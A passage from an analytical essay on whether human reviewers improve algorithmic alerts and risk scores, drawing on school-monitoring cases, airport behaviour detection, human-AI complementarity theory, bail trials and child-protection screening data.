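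Outsiders can rarely check any of this, since the companies do not disclose their false-alarm rates and the Lawrence count is known only through an Associated Press public records request. Students there had more trouble getting records. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reported that the district had quietly replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, and had taken months to answer student journalists' requests for documents about the change. A federal judge found that the district had not acted in good faith and ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. Their wider case claims that the monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom, and is due before a jury in January 2027.

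### Who had the context

In August 2023, police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over a message in a school chat. According to Lurye, her friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's software flagged the message, and she was under arrest before the morning was over. Her mother says that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

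The mother called the message wrong and stupid but said the context showed it was no threat. The friends knew that context but were not reviewing the alert, and school staff could have learned it by asking them. But a new state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left little time for questions. Patterson said the school should have treated the message as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment."

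In Marana, Arizona, a high school suspended a student with a clean disciplinary record even after his mother explained the context of a joke he had written. He was at home before class, drafting an email to his teacher about a bad grade. He typed and deleted several jokes, the last of which said he would "shoot up da skool" unless he got a better grade. EFF, a digital-rights group that supports the family in court, says he read it to his mother in a silly voice and then deleted it. Within the hour, the principal called with a screenshot from Gaggle. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to Arizona Agenda, which also reported that the family had sued in federal court. The case was still undecided in September 2026, when Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, argued that by not sending the email, the boy had shown the self-restraint a school should want.

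The mother had heard the boy's tone of voice, which a screenshot cannot record, but the school gave her evidence too little weight to change the outcome. One can have some sympathy with the principal, because a parent can be mistaken about a child, and a school that ignores a written threat will be blamed harshly if the threat proves real. Those risks are a reason to find out more, for example by talking to the boy and his teachers.

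Even with more time and a more complete record, officials reviewing the same case can still disagree about what someone meant. In Cobb County, Georgia, a district expelled an eighth-grader who had warned his friends about a threat to their school. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that state officials were torn over whether to reverse the expulsion because they disagreed about his intent. The state board upheld the expulsion, and a judge later overturned it.

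People close to a situation can also misread it. ProPublica described a case, with no software involved, in which an autistic 11-year-old in Chattanooga overheard one student ask another whether he was going to shoot up the school. The boy thought the other student was about to say yes, so he said it for him. Students at his school who heard about it were the first to misread what he had said, and they reported him for making a threat. Administrators told him he could come back the next day, but a sheriff's deputy came for him a few hours later. The school paid his family $100,000 to settle a lawsuit.

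### Predicting violence on CCTV

These cases were newsworthy because they went wrong, so they are a poorer guide than experiments to how well people judge threats on average. *What happens next?* (Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues, 2004) tested whether viewers could tell from real security footage that trouble was coming. It used 100 scenes from British towns and cities. Eighteen led to a fight or vandalism, another 18 looked as similar to these as possible but led to neither, and 64 were ordinary street scenes. Fifty professional observers and fifty people without experience rated each scene on a six-point scale.

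Both groups could distinguish the scenes that led to crime from those that didn't, including the lookalikes. Gestures and body position were the most useful clues. The novices did about as well as the professionals, although most of the professionals were men and a second experiment did not rule out that women are better at the task. This is good evidence for premise 2, because the viewers had never met the people on the screen and could still use ordinary social perception to predict something about what would happen next.

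The viewers did better than guessing but were far from reliable. Nearly one scene in five ended in crime, a much higher share than any street camera records. The viewers could also give each scene their attention, which SNCF's operators cannot do with more than a thousand cameras each. And the people in the study were doing little to hide their mood, as is common before a fight, whereas someone carrying a bomb through an airport has every reason to appear calm.

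### Judging intent at the airport

The United States has tried to detect hidden intent on a large scale through a program called SPOT. From 2007 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) deployed officers at airports to identify dangerous passengers by their behaviour. By 2012 the program had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports. They worked in pairs, watched the queue for signs of stress, fear or deception, and added up points for the signs they saw. They had less than half a minute for an average passenger. A passenger whose points passed a threshold was searched and drawn into casual conversation, and one who reached a higher threshold was referred to the police.

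The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found no good evidence that passengers' behaviour can be used to identify threats at airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) reviewed four meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier ones, covering more than 400 experiments on lie detection. People who judged by behaviour were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People with training in fields such as law enforcement did no better than anyone else. This is partly because popular beliefs about lying are wrong. Many people expect liars to move their hands and feet more, but in experiments they tend to move less. Hardly any research had examined whether behaviour reveals what a person intends to do later, which is what matters at an airport.

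A volunteer lying in a laboratory has less to lose than a smuggler and may give less away. A Department of Homeland Security study from real airports found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the measure. GAO did not accept this finding. The officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers picked for their behaviour also started with more points, so they were more likely to be referred to the police and arrested. Most of those arrests were for things like outstanding warrants and drunkenness, so they don't show that officers can recognise a terrorist.

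The department disagreed with GAO's reading of the evidence, but the TSA cut the program's funding and shortened its list of signs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) then checked all 178 sources that the TSA cited for the new list. Only three provided valid evidence for the signs they were cited to support, and 28 of the 36 signs had no valid evidence. Many of the sources were news articles and opinion pieces.

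SPOT officers also differed greatly in how often they referred passengers. Over two years, their rates ranged from 0 to 26 referrals per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 of 2,199 officers had no part in any referral. GAO interviewed 25 officers, and 21 said that colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than anything else. That could be reasonable, since officers were supposed to compare passengers with what was normal at their airport, and airports have different passengers. But the agency had no data that could show whether the differences came from good local knowledge or from local habit.

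The evidence on bias is thinner but worrying. GAO described a small 2010 study of a similar program in another country, where security officials questioned passengers selected for their behaviour more often than passengers selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers selected for their behaviour with others of similar physical appearance. They concluded that the original result "was more the result of profiling" than of observing behaviour. An officer may sincerely believe that a passenger seems nervous when the officer is mostly reacting to the passenger's appearance. Human review therefore does not necessarily correct a biased detector, and it can add its own bias.

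Several studies in the 2013 review had more encouraging results when interviewers asked unexpected questions. A smuggler can rehearse a calm face more easily than an answer to a question they don't expect. This suggests that much of what people contribute comes from being able to ask questions, which a reviewer watching a screen usually can't do.

### When the reviewer is remote

Premise 2 is strongest when the reviewer knows the people and the place, or can quickly ask someone who does. These studies didn't measure how much familiarity improves accuracy, and the missed suicide risks show that familiarity is not always enough. But the facts that resolved the false alarms were mostly local, such as what was in a photograph or how a boy had said a sentence. When people judge strangers on a screen, they can recognize open aggression and obvious jokes, but they are close to guessing about concealed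 intent.

A remote reviewer therefore relies mainly on general knowledge of how people behave and talk. This is still a clear advantage over keyword software, but much less of one over general-purpose models, which can also recognise a book report and predict everyday norms. A contractor with 12 seconds and a snippet of text has no more information about the student or the school than these models have.

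## When a human and a machine together beat the better of the two

Under Premise 3, people and task-specific systems make different errors. How much a pair can gain from this depends on how far their errors overlap and how well they settle disagreements.

### What counts as complementarity

Complementarity has a strict definition. On the same set of cases, the final decisions must be right more often than the person's own and more often than the machine's:

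accuracy of the final decisions > the higher of the person's accuracy and the machine's accuracy

If a person alone is right 76% of the time, a machine 80% and the pair 79%, the machine has helped the person, but the pair has not achieved complementarity. On accuracy alone, an agency with these results should let the machine decide.

Several weaker claims can be mistaken for complementarity. One is that a person does better with the machine than without it. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) reasonably counts this as a real improvement on relying on people alone, but it gives no reason to keep the person. Another is that the pair is faster or covers more ground, as when software lets a few dozen SNCF staff make some use of 70,000 cameras. That can be worth having even if no single decision becomes more accurate. A third is that the two have different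 skills, which can contribute to complementarity but doesn't establish it.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes a stricter test that compares the pair with the better of the two individual answers on each case, instead of with the member that is better on average. A reviewer who only chooses between their own answer and the machine's can never pass, because even perfect choices would only match the better answer. For a reviewer who confirms or dismisses alerts, this benchmark is more useful as an upper limit than as a pass mark.

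Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 studies and found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than their better member. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) puts the share that achieved complementarity at 30%. The pooled studies end in mid-2023, so the figure may differ for current models.

### Errors on the same cases

Suppose a detector and a police officer each judge 90 of 100 night-time stills correctly, and both get the same ten wrong, perhaps because those ten are too dark to show what someone is holding. The officer then confirms all the detector's mistakes, and the pair is 90% accurate, the same as either alone. Training the officer when to overrule the detector would not help, because the two never disagree.

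Error correlation measures this overlap. It is 0 when an error by one judge says nothing about the other, and 1 when two equally accurate judges always fail together. If h is the person's error rate, m the machine's and b the share of cases that both get wrong, then

error correlation = (b − h × m) / √(h(1 − h) × m(1 − m))

For two judges who are each right on 90 of the 100 stills, the overlap sets the most that the pair can achieve.

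| Stills both get wrong | Error correlation | Disagreements | Accuracy if someone settles every disagreement correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18 | 99% |
| 6 | 0.56 | 8 | 94% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 90% |

With six shared errors, the pair has to settle at least five of the eight disagreements correctly to do better than 90%.

In practice, human and machine errors usually overlap in part. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of three people with an AI model on questions about AI safety. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%, but on partly different questions, so choosing the better answer each time would have been right about 78% of the time. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models. This suggests that a person can check a model better than a second model can, but the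 evidence comes from one pair of models and from questions very different from camera alerts.

People can also have little room to correct the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was right and people wrong far more often than the reverse on most of the datasets. People could still correct some of the AI's errors, but only if something directed them to the right few cases. Premise 3 therefore seems true in a modest form: people and AI make somewhat different errors, and how different depends on the task.

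### Settling the disagreements

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out how a human and a machine must handle their disagreements. For each case, they recorded whether the person alone, the machine and the final decision were each right, which gives eight possible patterns. They counted these patterns in seven medical studies in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the machine's and then made a final decision. The table gives the counts for knee MRI scans and video clips of colorectal lesions.

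| Person alone | Machine | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
| right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |

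The two conditions that matter are human correction and algorithmic correction. Human correction holds if the machine is wrong more often than right when the person and the machine disagree and the final decision follows the person. Algorithmic correction holds if the person is wrong more often than right when they disagree and the final decision follows the machine.

Suppose also that whenever the person and the machine agree, the final decision follows their shared verdict. The final decision then differs from the machine's verdict only where the person has overruled the machine. Each overruling adds a correct decision if it is justified and removes one if it is not, so the pair beats the machine exactly when human correction holds. By the same reasoning, the pair beats the person exactly when algorithmic correction holds. Complementarity therefore occurs exactly when both conditions hold.

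When the machine is more accurate than the person, any pair that beats the machine also beats the person, so the pair's success depends only on the person's corrections. More agencies will be in this position as detectors improve. Human review will then make their decisions more accurate only if reviewers are right more than half the time when they overrule the machine.

In the knee MRI study, radiologists disagreed with a simulated AI system in 507 of 1,548 decisions. They kept their own view in 440 of those cases and were right in 202 and wrong in 238, so human correction narrowly failed. Algorithmic correction held, since the system was right in 46 of the 67 cases where they deferred to it. The final decisions were right 1,196 times (77%), which was better than the radiologists alone (1,181, or 76%) but worse than the system alone (1,242, or 80%). Settling every disagreement correctly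 would have raised accuracy to about 95%.

The endoscopists in the colorectal study used a real AI tool that was less accurate than they were. They disagreed with it in 2,572 of 10,580 decisions. When they kept their own view, they were right 79% of the time (954 of 1,205), and when they adopted the tool's, they were right 60% of the time (827 of 1,367), so both conditions held. The final decisions were 80% accurate, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the tool alone.

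These endoscopists also changed their verdict 418 times after the tool had agreed with it, which the simple theorem does not allow. Campagner and colleagues prove that both corrections are still enough if such changes are right at least as often as they are wrong. Here, 245 were right and 173 were wrong. The endoscopists made 359 more correct decisions with the tool than alone, of which 287 came from the way they settled disagreements and 72 from changing verdicts they had shared with the tool.

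### The dominance trap

Complementarity appeared in three of the seven studies: the colorectal study, one on ulcerative colitis and a small one on spinal X-rays. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians and human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and attribute it to people being discouraged from stepping in when the machine is strong, so that nobody corrects its errors.

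Their own counts fit that explanation badly. In all four failures, the clinicians kept their own view in most disagreements with the machine, from 68% in a study of heart traces to 87% in the knee study. They overruled the machine too freely, which is what Meehl warned about with his broken-leg cases. In the colorectal study, where the pair did well, the endoscopists accepted the machine's answer in slightly more than half of the disagreements.

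Human review that improves a weak detector can make a better one less accurate, even if the reviewer's behavior doesn't change. Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of a detector's errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct results. On 1,000 pictures, a detector with 80% accuracy makes 200 errors. The reviewer corrects 60 of them and spoils 40 correct results, so accuracy rises to 82%. A detector with 96% accuracy makes only 40 errors. With far fewer errors to find, the same reviewer corrects 12 and spoils 48 correct results, so accuracy falls from 96% to 92.4%. At these rates, review lowers accuracy once the detector is more than about 86% accurate.

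All of this evidence is clinical, and five of the seven studies used simulated AI. Both studies of real tools found complementarity, compared with one of the five simulations, but two successes are too few to support a general conclusion. The method is also hard to apply in a school's monitoring room. The clinicians recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the machine's. If a reviewer first sees a picture with a box already drawn around the object, there is no record of what they would have decided unaided.

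People choose better when a machine's confidence is informative. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants worked with AI systems that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. More participants achieved complementarity when the AI's confidence was a better guide.

### Why confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that simple rules for settling disagreements, such as averaging the two probabilities or following whoever is more confident, can produce a smaller share of correct decisions than the less accurate judge alone. They assume that both judges are calibrated, so that among the cases to which a judge gives a 60% chance of a gun, 60% do show one. The proof covers rules that turn the two probabilities into a yes or no, always give the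 same answer for the same two numbers, and use no data on how the judges' errors are related. The only such rules that never do worse than the less accurate judge follow the same judge every time, except when the other is completely certain.

Their proof includes a method for building cases in which a given rule fails. For averaging, the method produces a set of 64 camera alerts like this one.

| Alerts | What they show | Officer's probability of a gun | Machine's probability of a gun |
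|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | gun | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | no gun | 60% | 0% |
| 27 | no gun | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | gun | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | no gun | 0% | 60% |
| 27 | no gun | 10% | 0% |

The officer and the machine are both perfectly calibrated. Each alone makes five errors: three missed guns and two false alarms. If the police average the two probabilities, each of the six real guns gets 35%, and they dismiss them all. Following the more confident judge gives the same result. Either rule results in six errors, one more than either judge makes alone.

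A force with good records could do much better by noticing that there had always been a gun when one judge gave 60% and the other gave 10%. It could then decide all 64 alerts correctly. Letting the officer decide except when the machine is certain also helps, because it removes the officer's two false alarms and leaves only three errors. A person who knows of a broken leg is in much the same position as the machine when it is certain.

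The theorem does not rule out a human and a machine together beating the better of the two. Reviewers can look at the case itself, and Peng and colleagues name two other ways to avoid the theorem's limit, which are using judges whose errors are independent and having data on how the human and machine behave together. An agency can rarely ensure independence, so in practice it needs the data.

### When combination cannot help

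Donahue and colleagues approach the problem by sorting cases into kinds, such as sharp and blurred images. They assume that the pair's error rate on each kind depends only on the error rates of its two members there, and that it lies somewhere between them. Complementarity is then impossible in any of these situations:

- each member has the same error rate on every kind of case;
- one member does at least as well as the other on every kind;
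- the person gives the machine's advice the same weight on every kind.

They illustrate this with doctors who grade the severity of a disease. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. Suppose the doctor is off by 1.15 on half of the patients and 0.35 on the rest, while the algorithm is off by 0.2 and 0.8. If the doctor puts a quarter of the weight on their own judgment for the first half and three-quarters for the rest, the average error falls to 0.45, which is better than the algorithm alone. If the doctor's errors are instead 1 and 0.5 and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65, the averages are unchanged, but the same weights give an error of 0.53, which is worse than the algorithm alone. A pair gains most when each member is much more accurate than the other on some kind of case and the person knows which kind is which.

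Both members of the pair may still find the same kind of case harder, as with blurred images, as long as one finds it much harder than the other does. The assumption that the pair's error rate lies between its members' error rates is more doubtful, because a person may look again and see what both had missed, as the endoscopists apparently did 245 times.

The requirement that neither member be better on every kind of case matters most for general-purpose models. If such a model ever judged every kind of alert at least as well as the reviewer, including alerts that depend on local facts, human review could not make decisions more accurate under this framework. A reviewer who knows about the school play still judges one kind of alert better than the model, at least while the model lacks the rehearsal schedule.

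### Bounds on error correlation

Guo and colleagues argue that above a certain error correlation, no method of combining two judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge. In image-labelling data, human-AI pairs below this threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while pairs at or above it gained 0.3, which could be due to chance. They assume that each judge receives a noisy signal whose errors follow a bell curve, and they exclude cases where people and machines reach new answers through discussion.

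A police force could not use their threshold as a number. For two equally accurate judges, they put it at roughly the judges' accuracy, so two judges with 80% accuracy would need a correlation below 0.8. But they say the formula is exact only near 50% accuracy. With 80% entered for both judges, the full formula gives a threshold of 3.2, and no correlation can exceed 1. Whatever the formula, shared errors still lower the accuracy that two judges can reach together.

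Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, reach a more hopeful conclusion using a different model, in which the person and the machine make numerical estimates with bell-curve errors. If the person knows exactly how the machine's errors relate to their own, any machine signal that adds new information will help, even when the errors are positively correlated. The conclusion is more hopeful partly because they compare the pair with the person alone, which is a weaker standard than the better of the two.

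Most people do not know how accurate a machine is on their own cases. Byun and Wilder show that they can still be sure of a gain if the machine is at least somewhat informative and the person's and the machine's errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. If the errors tend to go the same way, the machine has to be accurate enough, and the person inaccurate enough, to make up for the overlap. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models did go the same way in forecasting data. Asking a model to focus on what others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

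People may also count shared evidence twice. Suppose 10% of alerts show a real gun, and a long dark shape is three times as likely in a picture with a gun as in one without. Seeing the shape raises the odds of a gun from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. If the officer then counts the machine's alert as independent evidence, although the same shape triggered it, the odds rise to 9:9, a probability of 50%, without any new evidence.

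Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) modeled this mistake mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. When the person and the machine draw on mostly separate information, the machine helps even a person who makes this mistake. With a moderate overlap, a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one produces complementarity. With a large overlap, the better of the two should always decide alone. In every version, a machine that keeps improving eventually does better without the person, unless people also learn to use it better. This is a result about a model and not a forecast, but it agrees with the arithmetic for the reviewer who stayed the same while the detector improved.

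### Evidence of a reliable process

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity alone should not be the standard for judging how people and AI systems decide together. A suspect or a judge needs to know whether the process behind a decision usually gives adequate results. A record of complementarity is one piece of evidence that it does, alongside proper validation, trained staff and checks after each software update.

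A human and a machine can be reliable together without complementarity, because a person who always followed a perfect machine would be perfectly reliable but could not beat it. Complementarity does not guarantee reliability either, since two poor judges can do slightly better together than either does alone and still be poor. It can be seen only once someone has established the truth, so an officer cannot use it to decide whether to trust the alert on the screen or their own judgment.

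Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic laboratory that compares robbery calls with recordings of suspects. The examiner and the speaker-recognition tool are both accurate and usually agree, so combining them adds little. Each extra round of review takes the examiner's time and delays hearings. The laboratory welcomes complementarity when it requires little extra work but does not aim for it. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to require complementarity, because institutions would then pursue a yes-or-no measure at the expense of the wider process. That seems right for regulators. But an agency that defends its human check on grounds of accuracy is claiming complementarity, and it should have the counts to support that claim.

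Ferrario and colleagues want designers to aim for "efficient" complementarity, in which the gain in accuracy justifies the burden of the interaction itself. Their formula includes burdens such as staff hours and paperwork. They also mention checking that trade-offs between kinds of error are acceptable, but the formula does not account for how much worse one error may be than another.

This gap is serious for public safety. The school's detector in the opening example raised 12 false alarms and missed two guns in 1,000 clips, a total of 14 errors. A reviewer who dismissed all 20 alerts without looking would cut the errors to ten. This reviewer would even satisfy human correction, because they would have overruled the machine rightly 12 times and wrongly eight times. But all ten remaining errors would be missed guns. Before the school can say whether a human check has helped, it has to decide,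 separately from any measure of accuracy, how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss.

Average accuracy also doesn't show who bears the errors. Ferrario and colleagues recommend reporting separate figures for different groups, and a proof by Donahue and colleagues shows why. Under their assumptions, whenever a pair achieves complementarity, at least one kind of case comes out no better than it would have with the person alone. In their example of complementarity, the doctor alone was off by only 0.35 grades for half of the patients, but by 0.46 with the algorithm's help. If the kinds of case were neighbourhoods, residents of one might face more false alarms while the city reported fewer errors overall.

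## What happened in courts, child protection and emergency calls

If the argument for pairing is right, a person with a machine should decide more accurately than either alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, whose participants included doctors, students and online workers. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

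| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

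AI improved people's performance considerably, but on average a person and an AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together beat both when the person was more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

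Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. They may be right, but a reviewer whose habits stay the same while the detector improves would produce a similar pattern. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular court or control room.

In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the data. Pairs of a person and an AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from 171 comparisons, since most of the 420 papers never tested the AI by itself. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between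 the experiments might explain this. The update leaves out simple predictive models, so its results do not apply directly to the risk scores that courts use.

### Learning when to trust the machine

The experiments may understate how well people can work with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants typically had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case, which they need in order to find out when the machine tends to be wrong.

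Human-AI pairs that received feedback did somewhat better, relative to the better of the two working alone (+0.12), than pairs that did not (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so the link may have another cause. A stock-ordering experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with the link. Its 69 participants played a game in which they saw actual demand after each round. With AI advice, they made more profit than either the AI alone or people without advice, partly because they noticed lost shipments that the AI had overlooked.

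### Selective labels

Judges and child-protection workers rarely get such feedback. If a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. If a call screener decides against an investigation, no investigator visits the home to see whether the child was safe. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes, or labels, anyone can observe.

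Data from Dane County, Wisconsin, show how missing outcomes affect the scoring of overrides. In 943 cases, a judge decided on bail without seeing a computer-generated recommendation, which researchers recorded for comparison. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 284 cases. In 195 of these, the judge released someone for whom the program recommended cash bail, so the researchers could check for a new arrest. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail where the program recommended release, and the records can't show how many of those people would have stayed out of trouble if released.

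An agency that counts only visible outcomes therefore checks its lenient decisions but not its harsh ones. Similarly, a reviewer's dismissals of school camera alerts go unchecked if nobody follows them up.

### A randomised trial of bail decisions

The Dane County figures come from a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. It uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, September 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests. The judge received the score in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

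Randomisation gets round much of the selective-labels problem. Let q be the share of people who would have a new arrest if released on a signature bond. Nobody knows q, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Let r be the share whom the judge released and who did have a new arrest, and b the share who got cash bail. The missed risks are r. Of the people who got cash bail, q − r were real risks, so b − (q − r) got it needlessly. Adding the two kinds of error gives

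error rate = r + b − (q − r) = 2r + b − q

The researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, which cancels q. If seeing the score lowered r from 15% to 14% and raised b from 25% to 26%, the error rate would fall by one percentage point, whatever q was.

In the actual trial, the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate or to the numbers of missed risks and needless bail decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. The judge did look at the score, since agreement with it rose from about 70% of cases to 76%.

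The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, because no court would allow that. The researchers could still calculate limits for how the score would have done. Some outcomes are unknown for people like the 89, whom the judge gave cash bail and the program would have released, so the calculation tries the best and worst case for them. Even with this uncertainty, the score alone would clearly have led to more needless cash bail than the judge did. For new crimes, the data favoured the judge if a needless bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed risk. At lower ratios, they favoured neither. Ben-Michael and colleagues also reported results for violent crime in the 2024 preprint, and these favoured the judge even if a needless bail decision is only 0.35 times as bad as a missed risk.

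The judge with the score therefore did better than the score alone but no better than the judge alone, which is not complementarity. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases. The researchers also found that showing the score only for people with many risk factors would cut the error rate by about one percentage point. They tried replacing the formula with the language model Llama 3, which, like the formula, would have led to more needless bail than the judge's decisions. This is weak evidence about general-purpose models, since Llama 3 is old and received only the facts that go into the score.

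### The same score on paper files

A larger trial of the same score took place in four Utah counties, where judges make the first bail decision without a hearing. They read the charges, a paragraph or two sworn by the arresting officer and any criminal history they choose to look up. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests. The Utah judges were much harsher than the score, the reverse of Dane County. Judges who did not see the score granted release without cash bail in 18% of cases, while the score would have recommended it in 66%. Judges who saw the score granted it in 24%.

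Because there was no hearing, the researchers could deal with selective labels in a different way. They obtained everything the judges had read, so they could compare people with similar files who had received different decisions. This works only if nothing outside the file influenced the judge. That assumption would be hard to believe in a courtroom, where a defendant's manner or a lawyer's argument might sway the decision.

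The raw figures suggest that the score contained useful information. Among people whom judges released without seeing the score, 9.8% of those whose score favoured release were arrested again within two years, compared with 17.4% of the others. The equivalent figure for people who got cash bail despite a favourable score was 14%, but bail may have changed their behaviour, so this figure does not show whether the judges were right.

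Imai and colleagues raise a deeper objection to risk scores. A high score means that someone is likely to be arrested again if released, but it doesn't show whether bail would prevent that. Some people would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and some would reoffend either way. Bail would stop others from offending, and it might push a few into crime, perhaps because they lost a job while in jail. Even with a perfect forecast of risk, a judge would still need to know which of these groups the defendant belonged to.

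### Judges who overrule the algorithm

The Dane County judge did better than the score, but most judges in one American city did not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions there in which judges overruled an algorithm, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, first circulated in 2023. The data begin in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than if they had picked the cases at random.

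These studies handle selective labels by comparing judges who receive similar cases more or less by chance. Suppose a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of those released commit a new offence. A lenient judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000, and 100 of those released offend. If the lenient judge released everyone the strict judge would have, plus 100 more, then 30 of those extra 100 people offended. This 30% estimates the offending rate, if released, of people the strict judge would have detained. The method is less reliable than a randomised trial because two judges may disagree about whom to release as well as how many.

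Angelova and colleagues also found that the remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overruled it. Good overrides are therefore possible, but giving every judge the same discretion will mostly produce bad ones. The better judges presumably had much the same kind of information in court as their colleagues, so they probably differed in how they used it.

Public pressure does not seem to improve judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before a re-election vote. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

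A recommendation can also change decisions for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision 30–40% more likely. One explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the program's advice can share the blame for a mistake. An effect that large seems unusual. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that such aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

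### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-protection agencies have provided better evidence for human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving screeners a score from 1 to 20 that summarises hundreds of facts from public records. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from the home was 18 or higher, a screener could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

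For more than a year, a fault in the database queries entered zeros for some of these facts, so some of the scores on the screen were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with those shown. The fault had created an experiment that no agency could ethically have run on purpose. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the score was introduced.

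The screeners' decisions followed the correct score, which they had not seen, more closely than the wrong one on their screens. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. They were worse at disregarding scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all calls marked on screen for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those marked by mistake.

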